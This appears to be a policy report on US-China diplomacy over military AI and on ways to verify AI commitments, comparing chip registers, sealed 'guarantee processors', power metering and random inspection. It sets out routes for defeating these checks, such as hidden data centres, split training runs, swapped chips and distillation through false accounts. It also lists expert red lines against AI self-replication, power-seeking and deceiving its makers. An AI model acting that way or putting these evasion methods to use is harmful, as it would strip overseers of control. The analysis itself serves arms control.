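| REAIM call to action, The Hague | February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Political Declaration | 2023 | Launched it | Not endorsed |
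| UN resolution on autonomous weapons | December 2023 | For | Abstained |
| REAIM blueprint for action, Seoul | September 2024 | Endorsed | Not endorsed |
| UN resolution on military AI | December 2024 | For | For |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons | December 2025 | Against | Abstained |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña | February 2026 | Not endorsed | Not endorsed |

China has supported general texts and avoided more specific ones. The American position has changed more. Under Biden, the United States wrote or supported every text in the table, while under Trump it has supported neither of the two that came up. In Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, so Beijing has some reason to wonder how much Bessent's understanding binds him, even though he reached it himself.

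Formal talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Decisions require consensus, so any member can block one. China has said it would support a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but its definition covers only weapons that, among other things, a human cannot stop once they have started. A drone that its crew could recall would fall outside the ban. The United States has resisted a new treaty and pointed to existing law and its own rules, which require that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither position would prevent either country from building the drone fleets it wants.

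### An incidents agreement for autonomous systems

The most concrete proposal for reducing the risk of accidents draws on a Cold War agreement. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often followed each other closely and sometimes collided. In May 1967 Soviet ships scraped the American destroyer *Walker* on two consecutive days. The two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972. It required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations, not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at its ships, and to signal what they were about to do. It did not limit the number of ships or where they could sail. Officers from the two navies also met every year to review the incidents.

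Horowitz suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement on this model. It would give armed forces a forum for sharing information about the machine-learning systems they deploy. He thinks it could make an accident less likely to escalate, though he does not expect it to solve the whole problem.

Such an agreement could help if, for example, an uncrewed American patrol boat swerved towards a Chinese frigate in the South China Sea. Today the frigate's captain would have to guess whether someone had ordered the manoeuvre, the software had misread a wave, or the boat was about to attack. If both navies had agreed on a radio signal that means "no crew on board" and a minimum distance for uncrewed boats, he would know that the boat had no crew and had broken a rule. He could move away and leave the complaint to the next meeting. The rules could also make each navy responsible for what its machines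 do, whether a person or software was steering, so that nobody would have to prove why the software made the boat swerve.

The two armed forces could discuss military AI in the maritime safety talks they already hold under a 1998 agreement. They met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, while their presidents were in Shenzhen. They reviewed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air and set an agenda for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting* (2026). The article does not mention AI.

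Those talks have also proved vulnerable when relations worsen. China suspended them in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. For those 20 months, one of the tensest periods in their recent relations, the two armed forces had no regular way to discuss near-collisions. Beijing treats such contacts partly as a reward for good behaviour, whereas Washington wants them most when relations are worst. An AI incident channel could also be suspended. Placing it under the trade talks may protect it from military disputes but exposes it to disputes over tariffs.

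### Red lines proposed by experts

Researchers from the two countries have gone further than their governments. In March 2024 a group that included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao met in Beijing and agreed on five things that no AI system should do. It should not:

1. copy or improve itself without human approval;
2. take actions that unduly increase its own power;
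3. substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
4. carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or similar harm;
5. be able to mislead its makers about whether it could cross the other lines.

The fourth line shows how quickly such a list can become outdated. The OpenAI models that broke into the British institute's hardest test network already have much of the ability that the researchers wanted to rule out. It is probably too late for a rule against building such a model, though a rule against using one would still make sense.

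These lines also cover little of what could go wrong in war. A targeting program that identified the wrong ship would not cross any of them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that military limits are harder to write because experts have not worked through enough concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts, widens or prolongs a war. He also warned that commanders under pressure may rely on a machine's recommendations unless their governments define which decisions humans must make.

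A joint list of such decisions would be more useful than Bessent's phrase "major military actions". It might, for example, require an officer to personally approve any strike on a missile base or an early-warning radar. Washington and Beijing have good reason to want that rule, since an unauthorised strike on either target could look like the start of a nuclear war. They would find it much harder to agree on a rule for attacks on landing craft, where a few seconds could decide whether an invasion of Taiwan succeeds.

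### Leaked and copied models

None of these agreements appears to deal with AI capability that one country takes or borrows from the other. The closest statement is a remark by Bessent in May 2026, reported by TAG24, that the two governments would set up a "protocol" to "make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". That would cover criminals and terrorists, but not a Chinese company that distils an American model or a PLA unit that later downloads the distilled model.

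Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether "a stolen model" would count as an incident for the new channel. If a criminal gang stole a model's weights, the theft probably should count, because both countries would be at risk and each could help find the thief. If Chinese intelligence stole them, the channel would be of little use, because Beijing would have to report its own theft.

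The Chengdu talks in July produced no concrete promise on distillation either. An agreement would have to distinguish ordinary use of a model's outputs from the use of false accounts and theft. It would also require China to give up something valuable for nothing in return unless Washington eased its chip controls, and neither government looks likely to make its concession soon.

### What an unverified promise can do

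Nobody can check whether China and the United States are keeping the promise Biden and Xi made in Lima, but it still has some value because keeping it is in both countries' interest. Leaders have little wish to hand the launch decision to software, so both countries would want to keep humans in control even without the Lima statement. The statement made that shared interest public, and it gives officers in either country an argument against colleagues who propose automating the decision.

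The Shenzhen understanding is under much more strain. When the enemy jams a drone's radio link, the drone can either attack on its own or abort. A force that insists on a human decision will lose some of those engagements, and its commanders will suspect that the other side doesn't require one. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that the Pentagon wants to keep the option of letting machines attack on their own. Both countries can probably keep the understanding without changing their plans if it covers only major operations, but one or both will probably break it in a serious war if it covers every military decision.

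The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement had no inspectors either, yet it worked fairly well. A captain could see at once if a Soviet ship turned its guns towards him, and he could respond in kind. Rules about visible behavior, such as how close an uncrewed boat may come, could work in the same way. But a foreign captain cannot see whether an officer approved a target or only watched the software choose it.

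Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If they issue a joint text there that mentions military decisions, China will have accepted at least part of Bessent's account. If the text refers only to keeping AI under human control, the Lima sentence would remain the only rule about weapons that both governments have published.

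## What could be verified

Nuclear arms control worked partly because inspectors could measure things that a government could not easily hide or fake. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range, including the Soviet SS-20, but allowed the longer-range SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell the two apart with a neutron detector, because warheads give off neutrons and the SS-20 carried three warheads while the SS-25 carried one, as Fujimoto and Benz recount. Inspectors later used the same equipment under START and New START to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear really were, according to Sandia Lab News.

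Inspectors also watched factories. In June 1988 thirty Soviet inspectors moved to Utah, where they checked every vehicle long enough to hold a banned missile as it left a missile plant. Americans kept a similar watch on a plant near the Urals (Lifflander, 2012, *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*). Each side also had to trust the other's instruments, so START required inspectors to hand over one detector of each type for examination before first using that type, according to the US State Department's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment*.

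An AI model gives off nothing that a detector could pick up. The weights of DeepSeek's R1 fit on a wallet-sized drive, so inspectors could not catch them leaving a site by watching the gates for long vehicles, as they could for missiles. Counting does not help either, because someone can copy the weights without removing the original. A government needs a factory to rebuild a missile, but once inspectors leave, it can change a drone's software in minutes.

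Fujimoto and Benz say that nobody has a method for verifying that an advanced model will not make a catastrophic decision in a military role. They see a parallel in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which still has no formal verification system. Biological research, like AI, is spread over many private laboratories and has mostly peaceful uses.

Chips are easier to check than models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes chips and data centres as the only ingredient of AI research with a notable physical footprint. Most verification proposals therefore involve counting chips first, then trying to establish how they are being used without exposing the owner's secrets.

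### A register of chips

A chip register would work roughly like this:

1. The factory gives each advanced AI chip a unique number and reports it.
2. Owners report every sale and every move to another building.
3. Inspectors visit data centres and check that randomly chosen chips are where the register says.
4. Owners send broken chips to an agreed site for destruction, so that nobody can report a working chip as scrap and keep using it.

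New chips should be fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only three companies make the fast memory those chips need (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). China's own chip factories would also have to admit inspectors, or they would become the obvious way to evade the register.

Chips already in use are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace many of the rest but would leave about a million unaccounted for. Epoch AI has located far fewer chips. It has identified the buildings that house about 15 percent of the total, although it was looking only for large sites.

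American law may soon supply part of a chip register. Congressional leaders have agreed to attach the Chip Security Act, which is meant to verify where advanced chips are, to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. One option is to send the chip a signal that it must answer. Since nothing travels faster than light, a chip that replies within ten milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. Nvidia privately told a congressman that it could do this, although its industry association had called the idea "potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). But the version that a House committee passed in March does not require companies to build in location tracking, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위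 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). A register run by Washington would also do little to reassure Beijing about American chips.

#### Hidden data centres

A state that wanted to cheat could keep chips off the register and run them in secret. A site with 10,000 H100-class chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which is usually visible in satellite images. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection gets much harder below 10,000 chips, and that a state that tried hard to hide its chips might conceal between 10,000 and 100,000.

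*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could secretly train a model on 100,000 chips in an undersea data centre, but only under demanding conditions, and that underwater microphones might reveal the site. It considers a data centre disguised as an ordinary industrial building much easier to set up, because lorries and workers arriving there would attract no attention.

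### Inspecting a sample

Inspectors could detect misuse by checking a random sample of chips. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 registered chips, 1 percent of them are used for forbidden work, and inspecting a misused chip always reveals the misuse. Each random check has a 99 percent chance of selecting a compliant chip, so the chance that 300 checks find no misuse is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. Inspectors would therefore have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one misused chip. The result would be almost the same for a million chips, because it depends on the share that is misused and hardly at all on the total.

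The chance of detection falls quickly if the assumptions are wrong. If only 0.1 percent of the chips were misused, 300 checks would find one about 26 percent of the time, and inspectors would need roughly 3,000 checks to get back to 95 percent. If 1 percent were misused but each check of a misused chip revealed it only half the time, 300 checks would find one 78 percent of the time. Even 1 percent of this data centre is 1,000 chips, more than the 750 or so at which Washington's new rule on rented chips begins to apply.

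Sampling cannot detect forbidden work on chips that are missing from the register. It can also miss forbidden work that a registered chip finished before the inspectors arrived. To catch that, inspectors need a record of what each chip did between visits.

### Chips that report on themselves

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a device that would keep such a record:

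1. The manufacturer seals the AI chip in a tamper-proof case together with a second, simpler chip, the guarantee processor. All data going in or out of the AI chip passes through it.
2. The guarantee processor records what the AI chip computes and signs the record with a secret key, so that nobody can forge or alter it.
3. The processors in a data centre combine their records into one short statement, such as "this model took fewer than so many calculations to train". The statement does not expose the model or the method.
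4. If anyone opens the case, sensors trigger a mechanism that erases the key. It could also destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses.
5. If the owner or the governments choose, the guarantee processor can block forbidden work as well as report it. It could also stop the chip unless the owner installs an approved update every few months.

Neither government would accept a device that the other had designed alone. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest putting two guarantee processors in each case, one from each bloc, and locking the chip if their outputs differ. A hidden flaw in one processor would then be harder to exploit, because the other processor's output would not match. Both blocs would still have to trust the case.

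#### How close the technology is

Nothing like the full design exists yet. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but say strong physical security and sophisticated checks could take several years to develop.

Some of the technology needed for verification is already on sale. Nvidia's Blackwell chips can produce a signed statement of their configuration and encrypt the links between chips in a server, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains. This lets a customer check a rented machine before sending it secret data, but it does not by itself give a foreign inspector a complete history of what the machine has done. A research prototype, *PAL*M* (2026), can certify certain properties of large models on existing hardware, but its designers assumed that nobody would physically attack the machine.

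That assumption is a serious problem for arms control. The existing features protect a customer against a dishonest operator who works mainly through software. Under a treaty, the suspect is the government that controls the building and has plenty of time to take the machines apart. Nvidia's design does not account for sophisticated physical attacks, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). In 2025 researchers disclosed practical ways to extract secrets from the protected areas of common processors, given physical access. *TEE Anchor* (2026) reports that a fix requires changes to the hardware, and notes that closely guarded data centres are safer from such attacks. Guards would not offer that protection under a treaty, because a state that meant to cheat would supply them.

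Replacing insecure chips would be expensive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost at $120 billion for 4 million H100s. Better AI could make the replacements less secure too, since the newest models are already finding unknown flaws in real hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that building checks that withstand highly capable AI may be very difficult.

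#### Checks that do not rely on the chip

Baker and colleagues therefore want several independent checks, so that a cheater would have to defeat all of them. Inspectors could attach meters to the power supply. If a declared training run should have used 80 megawatt-hours and the chips drew 100, the owner would have to account for the extra 20. The owner could also hand over copies of the model saved during training, and inspectors could rerun a randomly chosen segment from one saved copy to see whether it produces the next.

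To protect the owner's secrets, inspectors would do this on a small computer cluster that both sides guard. The inspecting side would supply the machines, and the owner would control what information leaves the room, ideally just "pass" or "fail". These methods could work with chips already in use, but they are less precise, so a small violation could fall within a power meter's margin of error.

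People can also report violations. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. A project of that size might be hard to keep secret. The US Senate has passed a bill that would pay people who report chip smuggling 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. But a Chinese engineer who reported a military project to foreign inspectors would risk far more than his job. Baker and colleagues also expect such checks to weaken as AI does more of the research and fewer people need to know about a project.

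### Limits on large training runs

If the two governments agreed not to train models above a certain size without each other's consent, they would use satellites to look for large new sites. Inspectors from the other country or an international body would check the register, read the power meters and repeat parts of declared training runs. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls for continuous checks inside declared data centres. Where the checks could not give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch off the chips and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off.

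How well this works depends on the limit. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> calculations. An H100 chip performs very roughly 400 trillion useful calculations a second in training, so 1,000 of them could reach the lowest limit in about a month, in a building that no one could pick out in satellite images. Reaching the highest limit would take them almost 80 years, and even 100,000 chips would need more than nine months. A limit at the top of the range is therefore much easier to verify, but it leaves more models unrestricted.

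A state could cheat by building a hidden site, splitting a training run across many small sites, or describing training as something else. The draft treaty suggests slowing the connections between chips, because training has usually needed faster links than running a finished model. This measure may become less effective, because during reinforcement learning a model generates attempts at problems, which looks much like ordinary use.

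Inspection would reveal how many chips a country has and where they are. This information is sensitive because some strategists recommend sabotaging a rival's data centres, and a record of chip locations would also serve as a list of targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. The comparison is fair for sites that satellites can already see, but weaker for any that a government has concealed.

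### Human control of weapons and nuclear decisions

Evidence that an officer approved a shot would have to come from inside the weapon or its command post. Aarne and Petrie suggest fitting drones with a version of their sealed chip, which could confirm that the software requires a human decision before an attack.

They call the idea speculative, and there are obvious ways to cheat. An army could swap the sealed chip for an unrestricted one when war began. It could also keep the human but make his role meaningless. If one officer approved 500 targets in an hour, a signed log would show 500 human decisions, but he would have had about seven seconds for each. A rule would need to specify what the officer must see and how much time he must have, and no government has agreed to anything so detailed.

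To confirm that a drone waits for approval, inspectors would have to learn how it receives orders and what it does when it loses contact. An enemy would want the same information in order to jam the drone.

Nuclear command is even more secret, and neither country is likely to let the other examine the software that carries its launch orders. Satellites can provide some indirect evidence. For example, it would be a warning sign if China began mounting many more of its stored warheads on missiles. But that wouldn't show for certain what the software does, since human crews can also launch quickly.

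Fujimoto and Benz make a stronger case for a promise to keep weapons under human control than for ways to verify it. They argue that each country might want its rival's weapons to stay under human control because it would fear a fully autonomous force more than a human enemy. If both governments think this way, they have a reason to keep the promise even without inspectors. Aarne and Petrie argue that voluntary checks on weapons could last as long as each side could respond in kind when the other stopped cooperating.

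### AI-enabled attacks on nuclear command systems

Each country could check a pledge not to interfere with nuclear networks by monitoring its own, which it already does without needing anyone's permission. Arms control treaties from SALT I to New START set a precedent for such a pledge by forbidding each party to interfere with the other's means of monitoring, such as satellites.

Limiting the pledge to "AI-enabled" intrusions would make it harder to enforce. A defender who finds an intruder may be unable to tell whether a person or a model wrote the code, and the danger is the same in both cases. A ban on all intrusions into nuclear command networks would avoid disputes over whether AI was used.

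The easiest way to cheat would be to break into a network quietly and wait. An intruder may go undetected, so the absence of a known breach is weak evidence of compliance. The attacker could also work through another country's computers and deny responsibility. To prove its accusation, the victim would have to reveal what it had detected and how, which would help the next intruder.

Checking the attacker's chips would hardly help, because a break-in like GPT-6.2 Astra's on the British test network takes far too little computing to show up in any register. Petrie and colleagues concede that even a perfect guarantee processor could not distinguish a search for flaws to repair from a search for flaws to exploit.

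A broader promise not to develop any technology that could undermine the other side's nuclear deterrent would be even harder to verify. Aarne and Petrie think it might eventually require monitoring a country's entire research system. They think the missile defence part would be easier, because foreseeable systems are physical and an earlier treaty restricted missile defences.

### Copying and passing on models

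Publishing a model's weights is easy to detect because anyone can download them. If the two governments agreed not to publish models above a certain level of hacking ability, each would learn of a breach almost at once, but by then it could not be undone.

When someone uses false accounts to distill a model, the model's owner can see traces of it, and Anthropic has found tens of millions of suspicious exchanges. To prove the case, someone would have to examine the copier's training data. The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* explains that Chinese regulators can already inspect the training data and algorithms of companies that offer AI services to the public. Beijing could therefore check a complaint, but Washington would have to trust the result or ask for access that would expose the Chinese company's methods and some of its customers'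 data.

Secret transfers are the hardest to verify. If a Chinese company gave a model to the PLA, or a spy stole one, the only outside evidence might be a procurement notice or an informant's report. Sealed chips could help by keeping a model encrypted except on approved machines, which Petrie and colleagues call controlled deployment. A company could then let a foreign customer use a model without handing over a readable copy.

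Random checks work well when cheating requires thousands of chips, but Aarne and Petrie point out that a thief may need to compromise only one device to extract a model. In the data centre with 100,000 chips, 300 random checks would have a 0.3 percent chance of finding the device with the broken seal.

### What a chip count cannot catch

Much of what the PLA is known to have taken from American models would fall below any limit on training. Training a student model with 1.5 billion weights on the 4 billion tokens that were enough to distil R1 takes about 3.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> calculations, by the usual estimate of six per weight per token. That is almost 30,000 times below the lowest proposed ban. One H100 could do it in roughly a day if the developer started from a small open-weight model.

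The finished student model could run on a drone, so inspectors who counted every large data centre in China would learn nothing about it. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their checks apply only to work that uses thousands of chips for months, and that small models may be enough for narrow military purposes.

Inspectors cannot recall a leaked model, and erasing one copy does not show that no others exist. A chip register would still limit how many copies a government could run in its known data centres, but it would do little to constrain a hacking unit that needs only a few dozen chips.

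### Ranking the commitments

Ranked from the most to the least verifiable, the commitments come out like this:

| Rank | Commitment | Best evidence | Easiest way to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limit very large training runs | Chip records, satellites, power use | Hide a site or train below the limit |
| 2 | Do not attack nuclear command networks | The defender's own monitoring | Break in and wait |
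| 3 | Do not copy or pass on certain models | Public downloads, developers' logs | Hand over a copy in secret |
| 4 | Keep humans in control of weapons and nuclear decisions | Records from inside the weapon or command post | Change the software, or make approval a formality |

The first commitment is much easier to verify than the rest. Governments could begin to check very large training runs within months, using satellites and company records, although dependable checks inside data centres are years away. The commitment not to attack nuclear command ranks above the copying rule only because the defender can look for attacks without the other side's help. If the copying rule covered only published weights, it would rank first.

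The ranking reflects how easily each promise could be checked, not how useful it would be. The limit on training is the easiest to check but would not affect most of the military uses documented so far. Human control is the hardest to check, but both governments have their own reasons to keep it for nuclear launches.

Further research could change the order. For copying, the most important advance would be a sealed case that expert teams from both countries have tried and failed to open. Such a case would make controlled deployment credible and might move copying up to second place. Human control would also move up if engineers could prove to a rival that a weapon will not work once its owner has replaced the sealed chip, without revealing how the rest of the weapon works. Research on both problems could start with small trials on American and Chinese hardware, long before a treaty.

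Research could also move the training limit down the list. If developers learn to train frontier models across many small sites, or with a hundredth of the chips, inspectors would lose their only physical sign. Fujimoto and Benz propose testing the more basic question of whether more computing power makes military systems more dangerous. They suspect the link is stronger for weapons than for AI in general. But if experiments showed that small models were just as dangerous in targeting or planning, inspectors could verify a limit on training runs perfectly and still miss most of the military risk.
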